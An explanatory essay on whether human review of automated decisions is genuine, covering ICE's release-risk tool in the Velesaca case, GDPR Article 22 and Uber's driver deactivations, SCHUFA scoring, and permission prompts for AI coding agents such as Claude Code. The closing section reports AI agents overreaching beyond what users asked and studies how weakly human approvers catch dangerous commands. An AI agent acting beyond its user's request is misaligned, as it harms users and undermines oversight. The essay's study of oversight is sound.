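William Joyce, a deputy director of the New York office, swore that it had no policy of refusing release to everyone. He said that 2,108 of its 2,477 arrests in the 2019 fiscal year (85%) were of people with a conviction or pending criminal charges. He added that, nationwide, more of the people ICE released were failing to attend their hearings.

The judge, Alvin Hellerstein, objected that neither point explained a sudden fall. ICE did not claim that the share of people with criminal records had been much lower before 2017, and other data in the case showed that arrests of people without criminal records had risen. The national trend in missed hearings was weak evidence about New York.

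The ratings are further evidence against ICE's explanation. Releases fell sharply even among the people ICE's own software rated safest. A different mix of ratings cannot explain the overall fall either, since the earlier rate for each group would have produced 1,989 releases and bonds instead of 113.

However, the ratings might not reflect other changes. Hausman's figures, as the opinion quotes them, do not separate people whom the law required ICE to detain. If ICE arrested more of them, the overall release rate would fall even if officers reviewed cases as carefully as before. But this would explain the whole drop only if the share of arrested people who were eligible for release had shrunk by about 94%.

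ICE also pointed out that the RCA was leaving more decisions to supervisors, and that staff were departing from its recommendations more often. More overrides do not necessarily show independent judgement, because detaining someone whom the software recommended releasing counts as an override, and an officer who detained everybody would override every release recommendation. Hellerstein answered that neither trend explained why refusals had risen so steeply.

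As another benchmark, the complaint alleged that immigration judges released on bond about 40% of the ICE detainees who had a full hearing. This suggests that many of the people ICE detained had a reasonable case for release. The 40% is not an error rate, however, because the judges often had more evidence than the officers, and people with weak cases may not have asked for a hearing.

An immigration judge refused bond to Jose Velesaca, after whom the case is named, because of his drink-driving record. A proper review by ICE might well have ended the same way, but he was still entitled to one.

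### When the change happened, and why

The comparison is less useful for showing when the change happened. Hellerstein says the office released around 40% of the people it arrested in 2013 and 2014. Since the average up to June 2017 was 29%, the rate must have fallen well before ICE removed the release recommendation. Hellerstein did not think he had to identify exactly when the change happened between 2015 and 2017. Monthly figures would show whether releases dropped abruptly in June 2017, as one would expect after a new instruction, or had been declining steadily.

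The June 2017 update also affected the risk ratings, as the plaintiffs' lawyers describe in a later brief, *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Enforce the Preliminary Injunction* (Belsher, Hodgson and colleagues, 2020). Before the update, the RCA gave 14 risk points to people who had entered the country unlawfully after 2014, none to those who had entered earlier, and one to those whose entry date was unknown. After it, all three groups appear to have received 14 points, and a total of 10 was enough for a high-risk rating.

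The definition of "low risk" was therefore stricter in the later period, which should have left fewer borderline cases in the low-risk group and made its members easier to release. Their release rate instead fell by more than 90%, so the new scoring makes the fall harder to explain innocently.

The rates alone can't show whether managers had told officers to detain everyone or officers were relying too heavily on software that no longer recommended release. In the cases that the RCA left to a supervisor, there was no recommendation to follow, so over-reliance on the software can't easily explain why supervisors chose detention. Other ICE offices received the same update, so if their releases of similar people had fallen much less, the cause would probably be local.

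After June 2017, the office released or offered a bond to 3.7% of low-risk people and 1.5% of the rest. The 3.7% represents only 12 people, so the difference is weak evidence of individual review, but it fits a policy that allowed rare exceptions better than one that allowed none.

### Why agreement with the altered tool proves nothing

ICE emailed its field offices about the update. According to Belsher and colleagues, the agency wrote that all the RCA's recommendations would now comply with President Trump's 2017 executive orders on immigration enforcement. In a memorandum about those orders, ICE had told officers to grant release "sparingly".

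The update also changed what it means when an officer agrees with the tool. Suppose two officers each handle the same 100 people. One considers every case and releases 30 people, while the other detains all 100. The original tool recommends releasing 30 people, including 25 of those the first officer releases. The altered tool, simplified here, recommends detaining everyone.

| | Agreement with the original tool | Agreement with the altered tool |
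|---|---|---|
| Officer who considers each case | 90% | 70% |
| Officer who detains everyone | 70% | 100% |

The second officer's agreement rate has risen from 70% to 100%, although neither officer has changed any decisions. When a tool recommends detention in every case, the agreement rate equals the detention rate, so it provides no separate evidence that the officer checked the recommendation or that the recommendation was right.

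The actual RCA could also leave the choice to a supervisor, but agreement with that output is no more informative, because both detention and release are consistent with it. An auditor should therefore find out what a system can recommend before calculating how often people agree with it.

### Ten minutes for each appeal

US courts are often reluctant to infer from speed alone that an official skipped a review. In *Albathani v. INS* (2003), Albathani, a Lebanese man, had lost his asylum case before an immigration judge and appealed to the Board of Immigration Appeals. One board member upheld the decision without giving reasons, which the board's rules allowed in straightforward cases. Albathani pointed out that this member had decided more than 50 cases in a day, or about one every ten minutes over nine hours.

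The federal appeals court was not persuaded that the review was missing. It said the case would have been different with evidence that the board systematically broke its own rules.

Ten minutes may be too little for a complicated asylum appeal, but an experienced member could read a short decision and a brief in that time. The figure is also only an average for one day, and the petitioner had no benchmark like Hausman's to compare it with. His argument would have been stronger if the same member had previously taken an hour per appeal, or had suddenly stopped ruling for immigrants. The court could also examine the immigration judge's reasons itself, so the board member's review mattered less.

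Courts presume that officials have properly done their duty unless there is clear evidence that they haven't. Lawyers call this the presumption of regularity, and the Supreme Court stated it in *United States v. Chemical Foundation* (1926). In the odds terms used earlier, it works roughly like high prior odds in favour of a real review.

Claimants also have trouble getting better evidence, because courts limit how far they can question officials about their reasoning. The main authorities are the Morgan cases, four Supreme Court rulings from 1936 to 1941 on fees that the Secretary of Agriculture set at the Kansas City stockyards. The Court first held that whoever decides such a case must consider the evidence. The Secretary then testified that he had dipped into the bulky record from time to time, read the briefs and talked to his officials. In 1938, the Court said it was not a court's job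 to probe his mental processes if he had given the hearing the law required. Lawyers questioned him again about a later order, and in 1941 the Court ruled that this questioning should not have been allowed.

The protection has exceptions. *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) allows such questions after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour, or when an agency made no formal findings that could explain its decision. Private firms don't have this protection, which helps explain why Bock could use a law firm's review log against the firm.

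The plaintiffs in *Velesaca* challenged a general policy. Congress had barred courts from reviewing ICE's discretionary judgement in individual detention cases. For a challenge to a policy, the release rate of a whole office is more relevant than one person's file, so the plaintiffs did not need to ask any officer why she had detained a particular person. Hellerstein acknowledged that courts owe agencies some deference, but wrote that ICE "cannot credibly dispute that which its own data strongly shows".

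Hellerstein also cited earlier cases in which judges had inferred a policy from numbers. In a 1994 case, a federal agency claimed to have departed from its schedule of fines in only eight of more than 300 cases. In *Damus v. Nielsen* (2018), two ICE offices had refused every request for parole, a form of temporary release, over eight months. The judge in that case could also compare those refusals with ICE's earlier record of granting parole to more than 90% of asylum seekers.

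### The injunction and the settlement

At the end of March 2020, Hellerstein barred the New York office from applying stricter release policies or practices than it had used before June 6, 2017. The order was preliminary, based on what the plaintiffs were likely to prove at trial, and it set no target for releases. ICE asked him to bar the office only from denying release "as a blanket matter" without individual decisions. He called that wording "useless" because it did not identify the conduct he wanted to stop. ICE appealed in July and withdrew the appeal in October.

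ICE held two half-hour training sessions and gave officers a worksheet for recording their reasons. An ICE official testified that the office had changed nothing else about how it made these decisions, and that nobody was assigned to review completed worksheets. The plaintiffs' lawyers said that the worksheets contained factual errors and that some decisions ignored points in the detainee's favour. A ticked and signed worksheet does not show that the officer would have released anyone.

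The parties settled in March 2022, without any admission by ICE. The *Stipulation and Order of Dismissal and Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2022) required ICE to make individual decisions, normally within 48 hours of arrest. ICE also had to give the plaintiffs' lawyers every worksheet and quarterly data that included whether the officer and supervisor agreed with the RCA.

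ICE had to remind officers that release was always available, even though the RCA might not recommend it, but it did not have to restore the tool's ability to recommend release, so the agreement data kept the same defect. The worksheets would be more useful for estimating review times. Officers had to note when they finished each one, though not when they started, so the time between an officer's finishing two consecutive worksheets would give a rough upper limit on the time spent on the second.

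### The 2025 ruling

Between March 2022 and February 2025, the office released 0.8% of people and set a bond for another 0.4%, Newsday reports. The total of 1.2% was even lower than the 1.6% that had led to the injunction. On August 7, 2025 (City Limits), Hellerstein ruled that ICE was violating the settlement. He ordered it to work out a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers and extended the monitoring by one day for each day it failed to comply, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*.

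The lawyers had alleged that from January 2024 to February 2025 ICE released one person and offered nobody a bond. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project reports this as a 99.8% detention rate, which implies roughly 500 decisions.

Changes in whom ICE arrested could explain part of the later figure. For some of this period, the Biden administration told officers to focus on people it considered threats, who would have been harder to release. But even if ICE had been right to detain 95% of the 500, careful officers would have released about 25.

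### Bond hearings since July 2025

Release rates became harder to interpret in July 2025. According to the ACLU's *Federal Court Affirms Nationwide Class Has Right to Bond Hearings*, the government announced that anyone who had entered the country without inspection must stay in detention and could not seek bond. A low release rate could now result from this announced policy rather than a hidden one.

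The policy could also distort the settlement data, which cover only people detained under the part of the law that lets officers decide whether to release them. If ICE moves people into mandatory detention, they drop out of the count, and the release rate can change even if officers review the remaining cases as before. A federal judge later set the policy aside for a nationwide class of detainees.

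More recent disputes concern the hearings themselves. *'Rubber Stamp' Immigration Judges Flout Federal Court Orders, Again and Again* (Moses and Healy, 2026) reports more than 100 cases in which federal judges ordered fair and timely bond hearings and later found that immigration courts had not provided them. Some immigration judges had issued "rubber stamp" refusals with no sign that they had analysed the detainee's arguments. The evidence in those cases was the missing analysis, not the speed of the hearing or the judge's overall refusal rate.

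A federal judge ruled that Haiguang Zheng, who lives in Queens, was entitled to a bond hearing. The immigration judge then refused bond on the ground that his detention was mandatory. The federal judge ordered his release because she saw little purpose in another hearing.

The 100 cases can't show how common faulty hearings are, since they include only detainees who went to federal court.

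## European data-protection law: when human review does not count

The detainees in New York had to overcome a presumption that officials do their duty. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives less benefit of the doubt to an organisation that says a person made its decisions. Article 22 gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may automate such a decision if the person explicitly consents, if it is necessary for a contract with them, or if a law authorises it, but must provide safeguards.

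Because of the word "solely", whether Article 22 applies depends on what the human reviewer actually does. Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan and an employee clicks "confirm". If she properly considered the application, Article 22 doesn't apply. If the click was a formality, the decision was solely automated and the bank needs one of the exceptions.

Whether human review counts can also determine whether the applicant gets an explanation. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that the GDPR right to information about the logic behind an automated decision covers only solely automated decisions. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, criticises this because software can crucially influence a decision that a person formally makes. He prefers the approach of Austria's regulator, which granted such a request in 2020 although the decision was not fully automated. Under the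 Dutch ruling, an organisation that can point to a human reviewer avoids both the ban on solely automated decisions and the duty to explain them, so it has a strong motive to overstate the reviewer's role.

### What regulators look for

Europe's data-protection authorities published joint guidelines on Article 22 in 2018. As Metikoš summarises them, human involvement must be more than symbolic and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Zwenneblog (2022), a law blog at Leiden University, also quotes the guidelines as stating that a decision is not solely automated if a person reviews it and takes other factors into account.

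An auditor can check for "other factors" by asking what information the reviewer had that the software lacked. The Cigna doctors who signed batches of denials reportedly saw no patient records, so they had almost nothing to add. But a reviewer can be useful without new information, such as by noticing that the software misread a date of birth. A review that considered no other factors therefore wasn't necessarily nominal, though considering them is good evidence that the review was real.

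According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) advised that reviewers should check a system's recommendation and not "routinely" apply it. This advice concerns how reviewers reach their decisions, so a high agreement rate alone can't show that they failed to follow it.

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft on automated decision-making (ADM), gives more detailed criteria. The reviewer should:

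- assess the decision at a point when she can still affect the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- understand the system's logic, limitations and risks; and
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

A human reviewer should review every decision about a person. Random audits can test that review process but can't replace it, because nobody reviews the decisions outside the sample.

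The ICO also does not count designing a system as human review, because that happens long before anyone applies the system to a particular person. The Ohio law firm whose lawyers designed and supervised a letter-writing process would fail by that standard, although it won its case in the US. Entering the data does not count either. The Polish job counsellors strongly influenced the profiles through the answers they ticked, but under the ICO's approach only their power to change the result could count as review.

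The Dutch data-protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), has written guidance solely on this problem. In March 2025 it consulted on a draft that drew on the European guidelines, scientific literature, court decisions and its own staff's experience. The draft had chapters on human factors, technology and design, process, and governance, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on tools for meaningful human intervention*. The AP's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes a complaint that "scarce precedents" make the task harder.

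The Dutch data protection authority (AP) published the final version of its guidance on meaningful human intervention in July 2025. The guidance covers a sensible range of topics, because a competent reviewer can fail for reasons that have little to do with her. In Poland, for example, the software had a design problem: it required counsellors to justify changing its result but not accepting it. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* reports that the AP expects reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm doesn't use. In an August letter, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), the AP urged the Dutch tax administration to draw up a plan for testing its automated selection tools against Article 22.

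### The UK's more permissive rule

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has changed this part of it. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* reports that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* reports that the ICO describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards".

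An organisation may now usually make a significant decision without meaningful human involvement, but it must tell the person about it and let them comment, ask for human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive information, such as health data.

Proof of nominal review therefore has different consequences in the EU and the UK. An EU company whose reviewers only click "confirm" has broken the law unless an exception applies, while a UK company in the same position may be acting lawfully if it provides the safeguards. But a UK company that believed its reviewers were making the decisions probably didn't provide the safeguards, so it could still be in breach.

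When a person requests human intervention, the second reviewer might also approve the result without considering it. The share of requests that change the outcome would be some evidence of whether this happens, though it would have the same selection problem as the reversal rates in the UnitedHealth case.

The ICO published its guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), while it was still out for consultation, and the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice. Its *ADM impact assessment* (2026), a draft from May, mentions evidence that organisations are implementing meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

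### What Uber could not show

The Amsterdam court's 2023 ruling concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had permanently closed for alleged fraud. *Uber judgment*, an article by the Serbian law firm BDK Advokati, describes Uber's defence that software looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of Uber's operational risk team made the final decision. Uber's internal protocols required them to examine other facts before confirming or ruling out fraud. If they did, their work would have met the 2018 guidelines, because they had the power to decide and would have considered more than the software's output.

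A lower court had accepted this account in 2021. EU Law Analysis (2021), a legal blog, explains that the drivers had not contested it, and Dutch civil courts treat an uncontested statement as proven.

The appeal court rejected it for three of the four drivers. It held that Uber had not explained how its staff had influenced the decisions, and it saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or heard their side. The risk team worked in Kraków, Poland, and Uber had not made its members' qualifications clear, according to TaxiPoint. WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers* adds that the court had no examples or numbers of cases in which the team spoke to a driver after a temporary block and only then decided whether to close the account. (The same summary ends by stating that all the cases involved meaningful human intervention, which contradicts its own account of the reasoning.)

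Uber's own documents also weakened its defence. Biber (2024) notes in *Between Humans and Machines* that the company's privacy statement described deactivating users for fraud as an automated decision. Its messages to the drivers were very general and mentioned no specific conduct. The court concluded that Uber had not shown that the human role was "much more than a purely symbolic act".

The remaining driver lost. Uber had sent the driver details of the alleged behaviour and said, without being contradicted, that it had held a personal interview before closing the account. The court found that this made real human involvement sufficiently plausible.

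An interview is relevant because a driver may have an explanation that the software can't detect, such as a faulty phone that kept cancelling rides. But an interviewer who has already made up her mind can ask questions and ignore the answers. A lack of contact isn't conclusive either, since an employee could spend an hour studying trip records without phoning anyone. The case against Uber was persuasive because several gaps supported the same conclusion and the company filled none of them.

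### How the burden of proof replaces a statistic

Nobody told the court how long Uber's staff in Kraków spent on each file or how often they cleared a driver. The drivers didn't need those figures, because the GDPR makes organisations responsible for demonstrating that they comply, and only Uber had access to the records.

Uber's failure to explain is evidence of a symbolic review, and the odds formula shows roughly how strong that evidence is. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of companies with real reviews would produce convincing case notes or examples when challenged, compared with 10% of companies with symbolic reviews. A company would then have a 20% chance of failing to produce them if its review is real and a 90% chance if it is symbolic. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.20, or 4.5 in favour of a symbolic review.

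The ratio would be lower if companies had a good reason to keep the evidence secret. In response to the drivers' requests for information, Uber argued that details of its anti-fraud processes would help fraudsters and competitors. If such concerns meant that only 40% of companies with real reviews would produce the evidence, the ratio would fall to 0.90 ÷ 0.60, or 1.5. But a count of the drivers Uber's staff had cleared would reveal little about how the software detects fraud, so secrecy can't easily explain why Uber didn't give one.

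Putting the burden of proof on the organisation greatly helps people who have no access to its records. Daniel Bock depended on the law firm's own log to win in New Jersey, whereas in Amsterdam the lack of a record counted against the company. Claimants still have to challenge the company's account, as the drivers' defeat in 2021 shows.

The ruling is also more limited evidence than a good log could provide. The court found that Uber had failed to show a real review for three drivers. It did not find that Uber's staff approved every fraud alert without thinking, and it did not need to decide whether the three drivers had committed fraud.

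The drivers did not immediately get the information they wanted after winning their case. In October 2023, a court found that Uber had not complied with the order for two drivers and owed €584,000 in penalties, according to WageIndicator's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* (2023).

### The 2026 fine and the missing reviewer

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority (AP) fined Uber €824.99 million over decisions to block drivers made between 2018 and 2022. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, calculates that the fine is about 46% of the legal maximum.

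The AP objected that nobody reviewed the decisions at all. It found that software temporarily deactivated drivers suspected of fraud, and temporarily or permanently deactivated those with low customer ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the CNIL, the French regulator that cooperated on the case, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention".

Uber disputes part of this. In its reply, reported in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions and deactivations*, it says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. Uber has appealed, and no court had made a final decision when the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, published *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated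 decision-making* in October.

The two descriptions of how suspected fraud was handled could both be true. Software may have suspended a driver immediately, and an employee may have reviewed the case before permanently closing the driver's account. That review could make the closure a human decision, but not the suspension, which had already stopped the driver's income before the review took place.

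The two sides contradict each other about permanent deactivations for low ratings, and a simple review log could largely settle the matter. If no employee opened the drivers' files before the accounts closed, the time spent on review would be irrelevant. If an employee did open them, the dispute would shift to the quality of the review, as in 2023.

### SCHUFA and the lender who follows the score

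Sometimes one company calculates a score and another uses it to make a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay and sends the score to lenders. In 2018, someone with a negative score asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. The agency explained only the basics and withheld the rest as a trade secret. The lender couldn't explain the score either, because SCHUFA had calculated it.

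A German court found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the applicant's credit score is low. It asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the score itself was an automated decision. Advocate General Priit Pikamäe, who advised the Court, thought the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it as a consistent practice, in which case the lender's own part in the decision would be purely formal. The Court adopted the "draws strongly" test in December 2023.

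The Court did not say how often a lender must follow the score for the test to be met, but the test concerns a general practice. Agreement data are therefore more useful here than they were for the individual Uber drivers, though the data must be the right ones. The table shows an invented lender with 1,000 applicants.

| | Refused | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low score | 97 | 3 | 100 |
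| Adequate score | 300 | 600 | 900 |

The lender refused 97% of applicants with low scores, so a low score almost always meant no loan. If agreement means refusing everyone with a low score and approving everyone else, the lender agreed with the score in 697 cases, or 70%. It could present the other 30% as proof of independent judgement, but nearly all of those disagreements were refusals of people with adequate scores, who may have had too little income.

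Even the 97% doesn't prove that the score caused the refusals, because people with low scores may also have low incomes or large debts. A regulator could compare applicants just above and just below the lender's cut-off. If their finances were similar but the lender refused 40% of those just above it and 95% of those just below, the score would be the likely reason for the difference. If refusals rose only from 40% to 43%, the lender would seem to be weighing the score with other information.

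The result of the test can depend on the lender, because one bank may follow a score almost automatically while another treats the same score as one factor among many. SCHUFA may not know how each bank uses its scores, so the regulator would need records from the lenders as well.

A lender could also draw strongly on a score without rubber-stamping it. An employee might read each application carefully and still give the score most of the weight because she believes it is accurate. She would be unlikely to notice a wrong score if she didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it, so spending longer on the application wouldn't help much.

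### Thresholds, records and the AI Act

No European data-protection regulator appears to have set a minimum review time or a maximum agreement rate. The ICO's draft tells organisations to record how a person was involved in the decision but doesn't prescribe a format. The 2018 guidelines similarly ask organisations assessing a system's risks to record the degree of human involvement and the stage at which it happens.

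Judging by the Uber ruling, a company in Uber's position would want records showing who reviewed the case, what qualified them, which facts they considered beyond the software's alert, and whether they heard from the driver. It should also be able to count the cases in which reviewers rejected an alert. Review times and override rates could support these records but would be a poor substitute for them.

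The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including many used for recruitment and credit scoring. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limitations, watch for automation bias, and override or stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to trained people with the necessary authority and keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months. Unlike those in Article 22 of the GDPR, these duties also apply when a person really does make the decision.

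The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a record of review times in its rules for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. These systems' logs must include when each use started and ended and who verified the results. The length of a use may differ from the time anyone spent checking a match.

As adopted in 2024, the Act was to apply these duties to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest. The Act sets no minimum review time or override rate.

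### What happens when the numbers become targets

A fixed threshold would be easier to enforce, but reviewers could meet it without doing a better job. An office worker told to spend at least 60 seconds on each case could leave the file open for that long, as the Utah researchers warned judges might.

Rubber-stamping might still be visible in the log. Proper reviews should usually take longer for long or complicated files, so an auditor would be suspicious if nearly every review lasted 60 to 65 seconds. But if the software blocks the "approve" button for a minute, honest reviewers of very easy cases will also finish just after 60 seconds. The auditor should therefore check whether long files take longer than short ones.

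An override quota could do more damage, because a reviewer may have to change correct decisions to meet it. Suppose a system gets 20 of 1,000 cases wrong. A fairly careful reviewer corrects 15 of them and mistakenly changes 10 correct outputs, so her override rate is 2.5% and 15 decisions are wrong after her review. If her manager then sets a quota of 5%, she has to change 25 more outputs. If she picks them at random, almost all of them will have been correct, leaving about 40 wrong decisions, twice as many as with no review.

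There is some evidence that people adapt to how their work is monitored, such as the "click and close" habit at Cigna and the Polish counsellors who adjusted their answers instead of the profile. But neither case is known to have involved a minimum review time or an override quota, so they are only indirect evidence of how reviewers would respond to one.

Companies could still produce the individual records that the Amsterdam court asked for without properly reviewing each case. Once they know that an interview helped Uber win against one driver, they could phone every driver for a minute and log the call. Staff can also paste the same reasons into every file.

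These are good arguments against publishing a threshold or rewarding reviewers for reaching one, but weaker ones against collecting the figures. An auditor can use review times and override rates to choose which files to read without giving reviewers a number to aim for. Tests with seeded errors are harder to game than either measure, as long as reviewers can't recognise the errors.

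## Permission prompts for AI coding agents

Users of AI coding agents are among the few reviewers for whom a company has published both an override rate and the result of a seeded-error test. A coding agent is an AI system that writes software by acting on the programmer's computer, for example by editing files and running commands. A wrong command can delete a folder or upload private data, and the finished code may show no trace of it. Agents therefore commonly ask the user's permission before acting.

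### How the prompts produce a log

Claude Code, a coding agent sold by Anthropic, was designed to ask before it ran a command or changed a file. The user can approve the action once, refuse it, or tell the program not to ask again about commands of that kind. Users can also write rules for what to allow, or turn the prompts off altogether.

A coding agent has to wait for an answer to a permission prompt, so it can easily record the answer. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring* documentation page, an organisation can log whether each decision was "accept" or "reject", whether it came from the user or a saved rule, and how long the agent waited for it. These records are enough to calculate an override rate and estimate review time.

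As with other logs, the waiting time may include time away from the screen. The override rate depends on whether it includes actions that saved rules allow, which nobody reviews. If an agent takes 1,000 actions, saved rules allow 900, and the user refuses three of the other 100, the override rate is 3% of prompts but 0.3% of actions.

Few developers seem to keep such records. In a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, only 20% reported logging or auditing what the agents did (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026).

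### What a 97% approval rate shows

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* states that users accept 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's later announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. Neither gives a sample size or time period. The fall in refusals from 7% to 3% could mean that users became less careful, that the agent improved, or that the company counted differently.

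Anthropic argues that such a high approval rate suggests many users are clicking reflexively, but accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If so, careful users would approve nearly everything too. The table shows three invented users who each see 1,000 prompts, of which five are harmful.

| User | Harmful actions refused | Harmless actions refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
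| Approves everything | 0 of 5 | 0 | 100% |
| Refuses 70 at random | 0.35 of 5, on average | about 70 | 93% |
| Refuses only the harmful ones | 5 of 5 | 0 | 99.5% |

The user who refuses at random looks the most vigilant, but has about a 70% chance of approving all five harmful actions. The perfect reviewer approves only half a percentage point fewer actions than someone who approves everything, and a few refusals for unrelated reasons, such as a change of mind about the design, would hide that difference. The accurate-system objection is therefore very strong here, and the approval rate is almost no evidence of whether a user would catch a harmful action.

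Nobody has published the real share of harmful prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible, in a sample of almost a million from the service other companies use to run Anthropic's models. Users presumably wanted most of these irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. If harmful prompts in Claude Code are similarly rare, most refusals must have other causes. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

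Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting work. This shows that users are willing to disagree with the agent. But they have many good reasons to want a different plan and few to refuse a command that lists the files in a folder, so they could reject plans more often than commands even if they read both equally carefully.

### Testing reviewers with known bad actions

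In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. One group of 34 had to approve or refuse every action. They approved 94.1% of the required actions and 40.3% of the overreaching ones, or about 73% overall.

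If the same people had seen 1,000 prompts with only five cases of overreach, and had behaved the same way, they would have refused three of the five and approved about 94% of all prompts, close to the 93% first reported for Claude Code. In practice they would probably have caught fewer, because people are more alert when more than a third of the actions are wrong. Still, a 93% approval rate is compatible with fairly good detection.

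Anthropic's own test suggests that detection is much worse than that. The company hired 1,053 paid testers for what they knew only as a coding study. In each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. Anthropic reports these results:

| | Dangerous commands blocked (of 1,053) |
|---|---|
| Human testers | 143 (13.6%) |
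| Auto mode | 937 (89%) |

Claude Code's auto mode uses an AI classifier to check actions in place of most permission prompts. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved and allowed six that testers blocked.

This is far better evidence of weak review than the 97% approval rate. However, the testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than a developer at work. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless prompts they refused. If it was 3%, as among ordinary users, testers were between four and five times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a harmless one, which would mean at least some of them were reading the prompts.

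Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits "approval fatigue", where people stop paying attention when they have to approve too many things. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic does not say whether it chose at random when each tester would see the command. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

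Anthropic also sells the product that replaces the prompts. It published the test when it announced that auto mode would become the default on several of its plans, and it advertises that business customers who use auto mode propose about 25% more code changes. This commercial interest is a reason for someone else to repeat the test, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

Anthropic's earlier post reports that auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The post calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who carefully check every action, and says it should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The test with paid testers compared auto mode with how people typically respond to permission prompts, which is a much lower standard than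 careful review.

A second comparison in the announcement is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the systems flagged. If they flagged more of them in auto mode, its percentage would be lower even if auto mode were no safer.

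### Interrupting instead of refusing

A user can supervise an agent by watching it work and stopping it when something looks wrong, instead of approving each step. Anthropic's autonomy study measured both approaches among people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. A "turn" is the period from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

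| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

The study came out in February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have differed from the others from the start.

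Anthropic interprets the figures as a shift from approving individual actions to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed. An approval log would not show this shift. Suppose two developers who each refuse 3% of prompts turn on automatic approval, so that they now refuse none. One watches the screen and stops the agent in nine of 100 turns, while the other leaves it unattended. A falling refusal rate can therefore accompany closer or looser supervision.

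However, the published averages don't show that the people who approve everything automatically are the same people who interrupt. Some experienced users might do all the interrupting while others never look. The interruption rate within automatically approved sessions would settle this, but the study doesn't report it.

Interruptions are also an imperfect measure of oversight. Claude classified 500,000 of them and attributed 32% to users supplying missing technical context or corrections, 17% to the agent being slow, stuck or excessive, and 7% to users having already received enough help. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. A drop in interventions can mean that the agent needed less help. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while the agent's success rate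 on the hardest tasks doubled.

Watching the agent and interrupting it is also a poor substitute for permission prompts on the few actions that nobody can undo. A user who notices the agent rewriting the wrong file can stop it and restore the old version. But if it deletes a database that has no backup, she may notice only after the data is gone. A prompt gives her a chance to stop the command before it runs.

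### Fatigue, or prompts that say too little

Developers admit approving some actions without much thought. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 69% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped the agent when necessary, which supports the idea that many people supervise in other ways.

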